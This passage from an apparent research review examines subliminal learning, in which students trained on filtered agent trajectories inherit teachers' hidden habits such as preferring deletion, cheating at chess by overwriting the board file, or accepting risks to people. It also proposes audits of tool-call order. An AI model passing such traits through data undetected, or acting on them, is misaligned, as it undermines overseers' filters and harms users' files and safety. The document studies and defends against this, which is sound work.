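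One can treat each student as a single observation. The standard deviation of the three rates is 25.6 points, and with three observations the 95% confidence interval is

$$35.5 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{25.6}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 35.5 \pm 64$$

The multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because three observations give a poor estimate of how much students vary. The interval runs from below zero to about 99%. A negative rate is impossible, so the formula is only a rough guide here, but the wide interval shows that three students are too few to estimate the typical size of the effect precisely. By the same method, the difference between their average and the baseline has a p-value of about 0.15.

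Most of the uncertainty comes from the differences between students, and training more students is the only way to reduce it. More test tasks would measure each of these three students more precisely but would do little to reduce the overall uncertainty.

Readers can be confident that these students acquired a tendency to choose deletion and still be unsure how often the method produces one. The individual results may convince someone who wants to know whether transfer can happen, but a developer who wants to predict how the next student will behave needs the wider interval. The comparison with benign students is also less clear than the comparison with the original model, because the student at 8.8% chose deletion less often than the benign students that scored 16.4%.

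The three students also trained on different amounts of data. In the same order, they had 64, 245 and 127 trajectories. The original design had about 340, since the filter removed roughly 15% of 400. The student with the fewest trajectories chose deletion most often, and the student with the most chose it least often. With three students, this ranking would occur by chance one time in six, so it is only weak evidence. If the relationship is real, more training on safe tasks may weaken the habit. The filter could also be responsible, because it removes more trajectories when the teacher mentions deletion more often, and Dang and colleagues analyze that selection separately. Either way, changing the "seed" in this experiment changes the amount of training data as well as the random numbers used in training.

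Other work suggests that the data may matter more than the training run. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on number sequences from teachers instructed to love a certain animal. The seed used to generate the numbers affected the students' preferences much more than the seed used in training. An experimenter who trained several students on one set of recordings could therefore get similar results each time and wrongly conclude that the effect was stable.

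LoRA settings also affect how strongly a trait transfers. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at a middle rank, where rank is roughly the capacity of the added parameters. The best rank depended on the trait. A preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. Dang and colleagues list a single rank, 16, and add parameters only to the model's attention layers. Dubiński and colleagues found that restricting LoRA to those layers strengthened transfer in several of their experiments, but they note that this is not standard practice, so a developer with a more usual setup might see a smaller effect than Dang and colleagues did.

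Nief and colleagues saw no transfer through number sequences in Llama 3.1, the same family as Dang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model. Trajectories may produce transfer when number sequences do not because they show an agent making decisions, even when none of those decisions is a deletion. But the results vary so much that the difference could also come from the experimental settings.

Some variation between seeds is normal. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable*, the rate of compliance with harmful requests varied across three seeds of the same model and dataset by a median of 5 points and at most 26. The deletion-prone students differ by 51 points.

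Dubiński and colleagues got far more consistent results in an experiment with a similar aim. They used an agentic chess task in which the model can beat a strong chess program only by cheating, for example by overwriting the file that holds the board. They altered a teacher's internal activity so that it tried to cheat in nearly every game, and had it continue sequences of numbers. Three students trained on the numbers tried to cheat in 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The students' average is 58.3%, plus or minus about 18 points by the same calculation.

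All three chess students trained on 100,000 examples and learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. The experiment also had good controls. Students of an unaltered teacher, and of teachers altered in random directions, produced numbers in the same format and cheated in at most 7.3% of games. Training on the format alone did not make the students cheat more, whereas training on benign trajectories made Dang and colleagues' students delete more in single-turn tests. The chess result makes it more believable that a behavioral tendency can pass through unrelated data, but it concerns whether an agent cheats during a game, not when.

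### A habit that depends on a trigger

A deletion habit would be harder to detect if it appeared only under certain conditions. In the first version of their paper, Dang and colleagues proposed testing whether a student could inherit a behavior triggered by a passcode or a particular state of the environment. They have since run this test, and the trigger did not transfer to the student.

Dubiński and colleagues show that such a transfer is possible. They trained a Qwen teacher to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teacher then produced number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. Students trained on these sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name and never on prompts with a male name or no name. They also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher had not trained on,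 so they had learned something more general than a list of names. Rates for individual students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%.

Dubiński and colleagues trained each student on about 90,000 sequences, chosen as the most characteristic of the teacher, and the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. When they used only the teacher's text, as behavioral cloning does, they needed 4.5 million sequences. That student first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. It reached 17.0% at best and had fallen to 8.5% by the end of training.

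Dang and colleagues' main deletion students trained on at most 245 trajectories. A trajectory is longer than a line of numbers and more relevant to the tested behavior, but the difference in scale is still very large. A student also has more to learn when a habit depends on a trigger, because it must learn both the behavior and its trigger. The failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that conditional habits can't pass through filtered trajectories. More trajectories, or access to the teacher's probabilities, could well change the result.

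## What can carry a habit through filtered data

Dang and colleagues trained students on trajectories from deletion-prone teachers. The students came to prefer deletion, even though a filter had discarded every trajectory that mentioned it. The result is even harder to explain in the revised experiments, which no longer withheld the deletion tools during the safe tasks. The students therefore trained on recordings of an agent that could have deleted something but did something harmless instead, and copying those choices should have made them more careful.

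Cloud and colleagues reported the first case of subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a teacher model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a filter removed any reference to owls. A student that began as the same model and was trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls.

Number sequences also let researchers separate order from content. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the teacher's numbers across all its responses, which kept the numbers but destroyed their order, much less of the preference transferred. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got a different result with small models without instruction tuning. They took an ordinary model's sequences and replaced every number with a random draw from the biased teacher's number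 frequencies, so no number depended on the ones before it. These sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in three Pythia models and 5% to 36% in four OLMo models.

A trait can therefore depend on how often items appear as well as on their arrangement, and how much each matters varies between models. A student agent might likewise pick up a preference from how often its teacher uses each tool, even if the teacher uses them in random order.

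### Short plans

Dang and colleagues looked for what carries a habit through filtered agent data by giving the biased teachers and the original model the same prompts and random seeds, then passing both sets of plans through the same filter. A classifier that saw only which words each plan contained separated the two sets perfectly. The biased teachers' plans averaged 9 to 14 words and 1.0 to 1.2 tool calls, compared with about 65 words and about 3.5 calls for the original model. They always opened with an imperative, which the original model's plans never did.

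In one task, the agent had to record load test results in a performance log. The biased teacher wrote one sentence telling the agent to use `generate_report()`. The original model wrote a numbered plan to generate a report and then archive it in the log.

This clipped style can't carry the preference for deletion, because the control teachers wrote the same way and their students rarely chose deletion first once they could inspect things freely. At most, the style explains the students' haste.

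The short plans also limit what these experiments can show about order, because a plan with one call has nothing to arrange. Students could learn from such plans to skip preparatory calls, but they could hardly learn to put several calls in a particular order.

### The trajectories that a filter removes

The filter discarded 84%, 39% and 68% of the trajectories from three biased teachers, and at most 3 of 400 from either control teacher. For example, a biased teacher asked to record the outcome of an incident review proposed deleting the review file. The biased teachers' surviving trajectories covered 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 prompts, while the control teachers' covered all 60.

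Removing whole trajectories can change a dataset in a way that no single trajectory shows. Suppose half of a teacher's tasks concern old data and half concern reports, and the teacher mentions deletion in 90% of the old-data tasks and 10% of the report tasks. After a filter removes every trajectory that mentions deletion, old-data tasks make up only a tenth of the remainder. The student then sees few examples of an agent handling old data without deleting it. Checking the trajectories one at a time would not reveal this, because each remaining one is harmless.

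However, missing examples explain only part of the result. The original model rarely deleted anything, and a student trained on few examples of old data should mostly handle such data as the original model did. Something in the remaining data would still have to make the student more likely to delete.

Selection can provide such a push. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, score each training example by how much a system prompt $s$ that requests a trait raises the probability of the response $r$ to a prompt $p$:

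$$\Delta = \log P(r \mid s, p) - \log P(r \mid p)$$

Most unrelated examples score slightly above or below zero. Each one has little effect, but when a developer keeps only the highest-scoring examples, many small effects in the same direction add up. Aden-Ali and colleagues applied a version of this to preference data, which pairs a better response with a worse one. They made models answer in Spanish by training them on a selection that contained no Spanish, and such effects carried over to other model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that training on such selections strengthens the intended trait more than training on a random subset.

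But a deletion filter discards the examples most closely tied to deletion, so by this account it should weaken the preference. The filter could still strengthen it if the surviving trajectories lean toward deletion in subtler ways, but nobody has shown that they do.

Dang and colleagues compared how much data survived the filter with how strongly students acquired the trait. In 8 of 10 conditions, students with less surviving data showed more of the trait. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time. A teacher with a stronger preference also mentions deletion more often and so loses more data to the filter, which could produce the same pattern even if selection had no effect.

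A habit can pass through filtered data even when the filter keeps most of the data, as it did in experiments with Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. At 14 billion parameters, the students chose deletion first 33.1% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the original model. At 32 billion, the rates were 22.8% and 6.6%. Every student chose deletion first more often than its original model. Selection by the filter may still contribute to the habit in the 8-billion-parameter experiments, where the filter removed much more data.

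A keyword filter that discards every run mentioning deletion also discards the runs in which the agent looked at the file before deleting it. The student's training data then has no examples of what its teacher does before deleting something, so the student can't directly copy either a careful routine or a careless one.

### The auditor and the tool-sequence probe

Dang and colleagues also had a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, audit the plans one at a time. They told it to flag any plan that implied or prepared for destruction, and any plan it was unsure about. It flagged all five destructive test plans that avoided the filter's keywords and passed all three harmless ones. It then removed one of the 1,200 trajectories. That trajectory called `purge_records()` and had passed the keyword filter because of a flaw in the filter's pattern.

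Removing that trajectory did not reduce transfer. The affected student's deletion rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8%, which accounts for the whole rise in the three-student average from 35.5% to 41.8%. Losing one destructive example probably did not teach the student to delete. Training seems to be so sensitive to small changes that comparing two individual students reveals little about their data.

Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, describe a similar failure in another agent experiment, in which Dixit removed every adversarial action from a set of agent trajectories. Training on the rest still increased misbehavior as much as training on the full set had. Jürß and Liò also had some success detecting hidden biases by averaging over a whole dataset of written answers and comparing the result with a clean model's answers. This supports the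 idea that a dataset can carry a signal that its individual examples don't reveal.

Dang and colleagues tested tool sequences only once, in a comparison of the biased teacher with the format-matched control, which writes equally short plans. A classifier predicted which teacher wrote each plan. Its AUC is the probability that it ranks a random plan from the biased teacher above a random plan from the control, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.73 to 0.78 when the classifier used only the sequence of tools and 0.85 to 0.88 when it used only the phrasing.

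The choice of tools in harmless plans therefore contains information about the teacher's hidden preference. This is weak evidence about order, though, because most plans contain only one call and so have no order to learn from. A test for order would need plans with several independent calls, and would check whether the classifier does worse when the calls are shuffled.

Even when a classifier succeeds, the student may also be learning from different clues. In this case, the biased teacher chose less consequential actions than the control in its surviving plans, so a student that simply copied those visible choices would have become more cautious instead of picking up the teacher's bias.

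### Divergence tokens

Two teachers with different traits often write the same thing. A divergence token is a position where they would differ. Suppose teacher A wrote the text $y$. The token $y_i$ is a divergence token if it is A's most likely next token but not B's:

$$y_i = \arg\max_v\, p_A(v \mid y_{<i}) \quad\text{and}\quad y_i \neq \arg\max_v\, p_B(v \mid y_{<i})$$

In the cleanup task, after listing the folder, a careful teacher might call `stat_file` where a deletion-prone teacher would call `delete_file`. The function name in the careful teacher's recording is then a divergence token, but the file name after it probably isn't, since both teachers would choose the same file.

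If divergence tokens carry the trait, then removing them from the loss should reduce transfer. A developer can remove them by setting the mask $m_i$ to 0 at those positions, as is usual for tool results. A fair comparison also includes a run that masks an equal number of other positions at random, to check whether transfer fell only because the student trained on fewer tokens. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026), which introduced the method, found that masking divergence tokens mostly removed the transfer of hidden biases.

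This result competes with an earlier explanation called token entanglement. According to *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, transfer doesn't require entanglement. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* explains that a language model has to represent many tokens in a limited space, so raising the probability of one token can also raise that of an unrelated one. Training on a certain number might then make "owl" more likely.

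In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tried masking on ordinary text, with students built from different models than the teacher. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people to meet an operational goal, and another to avoid them. Both versions then answered the same science and general reasoning questions. The students trained only on correct answers, which contained no harmful requests or refusals. Tang and Yen tested the students on ManagerBench, in which an agent must choose between pursuing its goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm.

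All three student models avoided harm more often when their teacher did. Two of them, Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, come from different model families than the teacher. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers based on a Mistral model, the effect was weaker, and almost absent in Granite.

About 2% of positions in the answers were divergence tokens. Most of these were ordinary words and formatting marks. The word "how", for example, was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and in none of its appearances in the other teacher's. Tang and Yen then trained new students with these positions masked. The table shows the difference in harm avoidance, in percentage points, between students of the two teachers:

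| Student | No masking | Random masking | Divergence tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |

Masking divergence tokens cut the gap by 64% for Granite and 28% for Qwen, relative to random masking. Accuracy on held-out questions did not change significantly.

The evidence is much stronger for Granite than for Qwen. Tang and Yen trained only one student per masking condition, but they repeated the unmasked experiment with three seeds. For Qwen, the gap ranged from 18.7 to 27.7 points across seeds, so the 7.5-point drop from masking could be variation between runs. For Granite, the gap differed by at most 6.8 points between seeds, well below the 16.6-point drop from masking.

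Masking also leaves part of the signal in place, because the masked token stays in the text that the student reads and the student still learns to write what comes after it. In an agent's trajectory, masking the name `stat_file` would stop the student from learning to choose that call at that point, but the student would still learn what to do after a lookup, including making a deletion.

### Rewriting the text, or removing it

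Paraphrasing does not always remove the signal from training data. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* found that small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed transfer. In Tang and Yen's experiment, however, transfer survived when any of the three student models paraphrased the teacher's answers before training. Students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often in all nine combinations of rewriter and student.

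The difference depended on the rewriter. For Granite students, it was 22.2 points when Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the text and 7.3 points when Granite did. The rewriter could also add a bias. Qwen students became less harm-avoiding after training on text that Ministral had rewritten, whichever teacher wrote the original.

Many divergence tokens remained after Qwen paraphrased the answers. Of the words at divergence positions in the original answers, 63% to 66% were divergence tokens again in the paraphrases, compared with 6% to 12% of randomly chosen words. For the same words at positions where the teachers had originally agreed, Tang and Yen found a rate of 38% to 55%. The signal therefore seems to depend partly on the word itself and partly on where it appears.

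Paraphrasing would probably affect a tool-using agent's ordering habit even less, because rewriting the agent's thoughts leaves its calls in the same order unless the rewriter also moves them.

On-policy distillation uses none of the teacher's text. Tang and Yen had student models write their own answers to 6,943 questions while a teacher scored each token. Qwen students avoided harm 28.4% of the time with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. For Granite students, the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%. These gaps are smaller than those from training on the teachers' answers, but students of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm more often in all three seeds for both models.

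Filtering words out of the text may not help much when a student learns from a teacher's next-token probabilities, because those probabilities also contain the teacher's preferences. Tang and colleagues trained students this way on the students' own text, with every mention of the target animal removed. When they also removed animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply but did not disappear if teacher and student were built from the same model. When the student is an agent, the teacher's probabilities could similarly favor `delete_file`, even on runs where the student never calls it.

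### A preference for an answer letter

The experiments described so far concern preferences for animals, risks and types of action. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tests something closer to a positional habit, the tendency to favor a certain letter in multiple-choice questions. The bias passed from teacher to student in 7 of 8 models, through data with no visible reference to it. The shift toward the favored letter ranged from less than 0.2 percentage points, too small to matter in practice, to about 10.

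In Qwen2.5-7B, masking divergence tokens reduced the shift to a quarter of its original size, which was indistinguishable from noise. In Phi-3-medium, the researchers found a clear internal representation of the bias, but it had no effect on the letters the model chose.

This is the closest evidence that a structural habit can pass through unrelated data, but it isn't evidence about the order of actions. Choosing answer B is a single choice, most like an agent favoring whichever tool is second on its list. A habit of checking the weather before the train times involves two choices, and the second depends on the first having happened.

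### Closeness in parameter space

Dang and colleagues could not identify what carries the preference for deletion, and they suggest that it may not be anything in the trajectories. Training moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's, and models with similar parameters may behave alike even in ways that the training text never shows.

Cloud and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical basis, which a simplified version can illustrate. Suppose teacher and student start from the same parameters, and learning to prefer deletion changed the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta$. On any prompt, such as a request to list a folder, the two models' outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where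 $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J \Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the step never moves the student against the direction of the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about, though it may be too small to change the student's behavior. The argument also requires $J$ to be the same for both models, so it applies when they have the same starting point.

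The evidence partly fits this prediction. A shared starting point helps a great deal but isn't necessary. In Tang and colleagues' number experiments with Pythia models, 97% of students built from the same model as their teacher preferred the target animal more than any control student did, and the median gain over matched controls was 35.3 points. When the student's starting parameters and the order of its pretraining data both differed from the teacher's, 19% exceeded every control, and the median gain was 0.8 points.

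*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* also suggests that transfer depends on details of a model's parameters. Adding random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student made transfer 2.7 times as strong in Gemma and 1.8 times as strong in Llama.

Parameter closeness is a poor explanation for Tang and Yen's results, because Granite and Qwen3-32B have different architectures and did not start from the same weights. It also doesn't fully explain Dang and colleagues' transfers from Llama to Qwen. In both cases, the text probably contained patterns that a different model could learn.

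In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) followed how a trait builds up during training. They measured how much more likely each response was under a biased system prompt than under neutral ones, and called the difference a preference gap. In a biased teacher's own responses, the average gap equals a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. After heavy filtering it can be, because the filter may remove the responses with the largest gaps.

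A single response's gap poorly predicted its effect on one training step, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When Liu and colleagues sorted responses into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each, a group's average gap correlated at 0.77 to 0.85 with how far its student moved toward the trait in 200 steps. Some of this increase is expected because averages are less noisy than single examples. The stronger evidence is that penalizing movement along the trait's direction reduced malicious responses in Qwen students from 29.5% to 6.4%, with no loss of accuracy on the training task.

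Blank and colleagues found that a system prompt that induces a trait acts much like adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a vector pointing in nearly the same direction. Resetting the student's component along that direction to its original value removed more than half of the trait-related behavior. When a vector could not approximate a prompt's effect, the trait did not transfer subliminally.

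The strength of the teacher's trait also matters, but its effect varies by model. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues varied how strongly they steered a teacher toward harmful compliance. Transfer had a sharp threshold in Llama-2 students but was more continuous in Qwen2.5 students. A trait that doesn't transfer from a mildly biased teacher might therefore still transfer from a more strongly biased one.

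### From a preferred tool to an order of calls

None of these experiments removed a particular order of calls from the recordings and then checked whether students still adopted it. Many ordering habits don't need a hidden carrier. A filter that searches for dangerous words won't remove a run for checking the weather before the train times, so that order stays in the training data and the student can learn it by ordinary imitation.

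When the order is absent from the data, the evidence is indirect. Dang and colleagues' short plans are the best evidence about skipping preparatory calls, though that brevity is directly visible in the students' training data. Divergence tokens are a plausible carrier for order, since teachers with different ordering habits will often predict different function names, but the masking experiments tested other traits. The argument from parameter closeness doesn't depend on the type of trait, so it could also apply to order, but nobody has tested this.

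A transferred preference for a tool could also create an order indirectly. Suppose a student has to check the weather, the exchange rate and the train times once each, and has picked up preferences for these tools with weights of 4, 2 and 1. If it always chooses among the remaining calls in proportion to their weights, the probability of that exact order is

$$\frac{4}{7} \times \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.38$$

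With no preference, it would be 1/6, or about 0.17. The student would also check the weather before the trains 80% of the time, even though it inherited only a preference for certain tools. Evidence that students inherit a preferred first action is therefore some reason to expect ordering habits too.

A constant preference for one tool wouldn't produce every order of calls. An agent that looks up each file just before deleting it has to alternate between two tools, so its next call must depend on its last one. An agent with a constant preference for lookups would look up all the files before deleting any. Testing whether an alternating routine can pass through filtered data would require two teachers that use the same two tools equally often but in different orders, and students trained on their demonstrations of tasks that involve neither tool.

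Tang and Yen's control version of Qwen3-32B would suit a simpler test as the teacher. It learned preferences such as putting the oldest event first and the shorter of two entries before the longer, but they did not train any students on its answers.

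## Finding ordering biases in training data

A developer can look for ordering habits in a set of trajectories before training a student on them. Reading every recording is rarely practical, since the coding-agent logs that Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) analyzed in *Graphectory Viewer* average more than 35,000 lines each. A practical audit has five steps:

1. Normalize the calls, so that different commands for the same action get the same label.
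2. Mark the orders that the task forces.
3. Compute order statistics on what remains.
4. Compare them with a reference, such as another teacher's runs on the same tasks.
5. Read the trajectories behind the largest deviations.

Many of the methods for finding ordering biases come from process mining, which uses software logs to reconstruct how an organization works. A log contains many cases, such as individual insurance claims, and each case is a sequence of events. In an agent's training data, each trajectory is a case and each tool call is an event.

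### From calls to action types

Raw calls are too varied to count directly. `cat notes.txt` and `head notes.txt` both read a file, so an audit should give them the same label. One call can also contain several actions, and a count of whole calls might record only one of them. For example, `cat notes.txt && rm notes.txt` reads a file and then deletes it. Jyu and colleagues use a Bash parser to split such chained commands. Labeling conversations takes more interpretation. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a language model reads all the sessions, writes a shared list of activities and assigns one to each turn.

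Labels can also be too broad. El Yadouni and Li (2026), whose *TraceCompiler* converts agents' repeated work into fixed programs, warn that merging reads and writes on the same resource can erase the argument that proves one call depended on another. An audit that labeled both `stat_file` and `delete_file` as "file operation" could not detect whether an agent checks a file before deleting it.

The labels should not depend on the order that the audit is measuring. Jyu and colleagues label a call to the testing program `pytest` as locating the bug if it comes before an edit, and as validation if it comes after. This helps a person follow the agent's run, but it makes this kind of validation follow an edit by definition. An audit should label both calls as "run tests".

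Removing repeated calls can also hide an ordering habit. *SkillGraph* (Liu and Li, 2026) removes repeated calls to the same tool within a run to build a graph of tool use. "Inspect, delete, inspect, delete" and "inspect, inspect, delete, delete" both become "inspect, delete", although one agent checks each file just before deleting it and the other checks them all in advance. El Yadouni and Li compare the calls' arguments instead. If the arguments change slightly until a call succeeds, the earlier calls were failed attempts and only the last one counts. If they differ systematically, as in one search per song, each call counts as a separate step.

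Some actions will not fit any label. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) sorted the actions of three coding agents into eight categories, and 8.3% fit none of them. An audit should report its own share of such actions, because they may include the habit it is looking for.

### Which orders the task forces

Besides value and state dependencies, which force an order, Yue and colleagues have two classes for pairs of tools whose order is free. The cleanup agent's calls could fit the four classes like this:

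| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The later call needs a value that only the earlier one returns | List a folder, then delete a file from the list |
| State | The later call needs something the earlier one created or changed | Make a folder, then move a file into it |
| Soft | The calls often come in this order, but the later one can run from the user's request alone | Look up a file, then delete it, when the user gave its name |
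| None | Each call can run without the other | Look up two files |

Soft pairs deserve the closest attention, because they include customary checks that an agent can skip.

Language models assigned these labels based on the tools' descriptions, required arguments and known output fields. Three models voted on each pair, and a fourth broke ties. Yue and colleagues kept 43,087 value or state dependencies and 104,416 soft ones from about 3.4 million judgments. They report no check of the dependency labels against human labels, though they did check a different judge, which scored agents' answers, this way.

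If the judges label a free order as forced, the audit will drop it and miss any habit there. If they label a forced order as soft, the audit will report a necessity as a habit. Voting helps with mistakes made by only one model, but not with assumptions that the models share, such as that one must always view an account before updating it. Whether an order is forced can also depend on what the user provides in a given task, and a single label for a pair of tools can't reflect that.

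El Yadouni and Li instead look for dependencies in the recorded values. They accept a dependency only if an argument of the later call contains a value that must have come from the earlier call. They must therefore rule out the user's messages, default settings and every other earlier call as the source. If another source is plausible, they mark the dependency as "suspected" and do not treat the order as forced.

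They tested an automated version of this rule on travel-planning dialogues from the T1 dataset, whose reference plans are executable code, so the true dependencies are known. Of the dependencies the rule reported, 92.8% were real, and it found 94.3% of the real ones, for an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of about 0.94. The F1 score was only 0.711 when they instead assumed that each call depends on the one just before it.

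The rule still missed about 900 of the 15,775 true dependencies, so an audit that relied on it would treat the order of those calls as arbitrary. It also isn't designed to find state dependencies, because in those no value passes from one call to the other.

### When changing a file's owner removes a permission

The most direct way to test whether the order of two calls matters is to swap them in a copy of the environment and compare the results. The comparison has to be thorough, because both orders can run without errors and still produce different results.

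Suppose an administrator's agent has to change the permissions and owner of a data file. It can run `chmod 640 report.csv` and `chown maria report.csv` in either order and get the same result. Neither command uses the other's output, so a judge given only their descriptions would probably label them independent.

The order of `chmod` and `chown` matters for some programs. A Unix program can have a set-user-ID bit, which makes it run with its owner's privileges instead of those of the person who started it. The command `chmod 4755 backup` sets this bit on the program `backup`. According to *chown(2)* in the Linux manual pages, Linux clears the bit when an executable file's owner changes, even if the administrator makes the change. An agent that runs `chmod` before `chown` therefore loses the bit, while the reverse order keeps it. Both commands succeed in either order, so the fault may appear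 only when someone runs the program and it lacks the privileges it needs.

An audit that treated this order as always free would wrongly report a habit when an agent correctly ran `chown` first on such programs. It could also dismiss a `chmod`-first habit as harmless because the order made no difference on data files. El Yadouni and Li's label "conditional hard" would suit an order that is forced only for certain files.

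### Order statistics for ten runs

Suppose an audit covers ten recordings of the cleanup agent. Every run starts by listing the folder, which the agent must do to learn the file names. It then continues in one of five ways:

| Number of runs | Calls after listing |
|---|---|
| 4 | inspect `a`, delete `a` |
| 2 | delete `a` |
| 2 | inspect `b`, move `b`, delete `a` |
| 1 | move `b`, delete `a` |
| 1 | delete `a`, move `b` |

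The first-action rate for deletion is 30% if every call after the listing counts as a scored action, because three runs delete immediately. It is 70% if inspections don't count. An audit should state which definition it uses, since the same recordings can make an agent look fairly careful or quite hasty.

Only four runs contain both a move and a deletion. The move comes first in three of them, so the precedence share of moving before deleting is 75%. An agent that chose the order by coin flip would produce a split at least this uneven 62.5% of the time, so the 75% share is almost no evidence of a habit.

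In four of the ten runs, the agent deletes a file without having inspected anything. In two more, it inspects `b` and then deletes `a`. So the agent deletes without prior inspection in 40% of runs if any inspection counts, and in 60% if it has to inspect the file it deletes. The stricter definition is closer to what most users would care about, but it requires the audit to keep each call's arguments as well as its type.

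A transition matrix shows what came right after each call:

| Call | Times made | Then inspect | Then move | Then delete | Then end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Inspect | 6 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Move | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Delete | 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Conditional entropy summarizes how unpredictable the next step is when one knows the current call:

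$$H(Y \mid X) = -\sum_x p(x) \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log_2 p(y \mid x)$$

The four rows have entropies of 1.30, 0.92, 0.81 and 0.47 bits. Their average, weighted by how often each call occurs, is 0.88 bits. The entropy of the next step is 1.91 bits when the current call is unknown, so knowing the current call reduces the uncertainty by 54%.

That reduction is typical of agents. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports reductions of 51% to 68% in twelve public datasets. A large reduction is weak evidence of habit, because an order that the task forces also makes the next call predictable. Individual rows are more informative. After the listing, the agent is free to inspect, move or delete. The entropy there is 1.30 bits, fairly close to the maximum of 1.58 for three options, so the agent has some preference but no strict routine.

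### Many runs from few prompts

Suppose a larger audit finds that `chmod` is the first permission-changing command in 96 of 120 trajectories. If the runs are independent, one can compare this share of 80% with an even split:

$$z = \frac{0.8 - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 120}} \approx 6.6$$

The share is 6.6 standard errors above 50%, which chance would almost never produce.

But developers often sample several runs from the same prompt. If the 120 trajectories come from 12 prompts, and runs of the same prompt behave alike, the audit has only about 12 independent observations. Replacing 120 with 12 in the formula gives a $z$ of about 2.1, and chance would produce a deviation at least that large about 4% of the time.

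Most datasets fall between these extremes. With $m$ runs per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between runs of the same prompt, the corrected value is

$$z' = \frac{z}{\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}}$$

Here $m$ is 10, so a correlation of 0.1 lowers $z$ to 4.8 and a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 2.8.

A simpler method is to count each prompt once, by which command usually came first. If 10 of the 12 prompts favor `chmod`, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, compared with about 15% if 9 do. Either result is possible with 96 chmod-first runs out of 120, so the total alone isn't enough to rule out chance.

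El Yadouni and Li acknowledge that the same problem makes their own confidence intervals too narrow. They treated the dependencies as independent observations, but the T1 dialogues come from templates, and the part they used has only 15 templates for each travel domain.

### What to compare an order with

A 50/50 split is often the wrong reference. The agent could start with `chmod`, `chown` or `setfacl`, so equal use of the three would put `chmod` first a third of the time. We also have little reason to expect equal use, since `chmod` may be the best fix for the problem in most of the 12 prompts.

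An agent with no preferences can produce uneven splits too. Suppose it has to make a folder and then move a file there, and also has to look up another file, which it can do before, between or after those two calls. If these three orders are equally likely, the agent makes the folder before the lookup two thirds of the time. If it instead picks at random among the calls available at each step, it does so half the time. Anyone comparing how often an order occurs with chance therefore has to specify how a random agent would choose.

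Comparing a teacher's runs with another teacher's runs on the same prompts is a better test of whether a habit is peculiar to that teacher than comparing them with an even split. Suppose the second teacher uses `chmod` first in 84 of 120 runs. The difference between the teachers then gives a $z$ of only about 1.8, before correcting for repeated prompts. Both teachers would share most of the preference that looked striking against an even split.

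A comparison of two teachers should use the same scaffold for both. Cho and colleagues graphed which actions followed which when four language models worked on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench. The models' graphs shared 80% to 92% of their transitions. They conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape this structure more than the model does. If so, someone comparing teachers across scaffolds could easily mistake the scaffold's influence for the teacher's habits.

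Comparing the teacher's recordings with the student's base model helps show what training might change. If the recordings start with `chmod` in 80% of runs, they would push a base model that does so in 10% of runs strongly toward `chmod`, but would have little effect on one that already does so in 80%. Comparing the recordings before and after filtering would show whether the filter changed how often `chmod` comes first, as it can when it favors short runs.

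All of these comparisons can miss a bad habit that every teacher shares, such as deleting files before checking them. *LLMs that Understand Processes* (Pyrih, Rebmann and van der Aa, 2025) trains language models to judge from step names whether the order of steps makes sense. For example, such a model should flag a process that approves an application before reviewing it. The benefit of this training for anomaly detection varied between models, so a person should check what the model flags.

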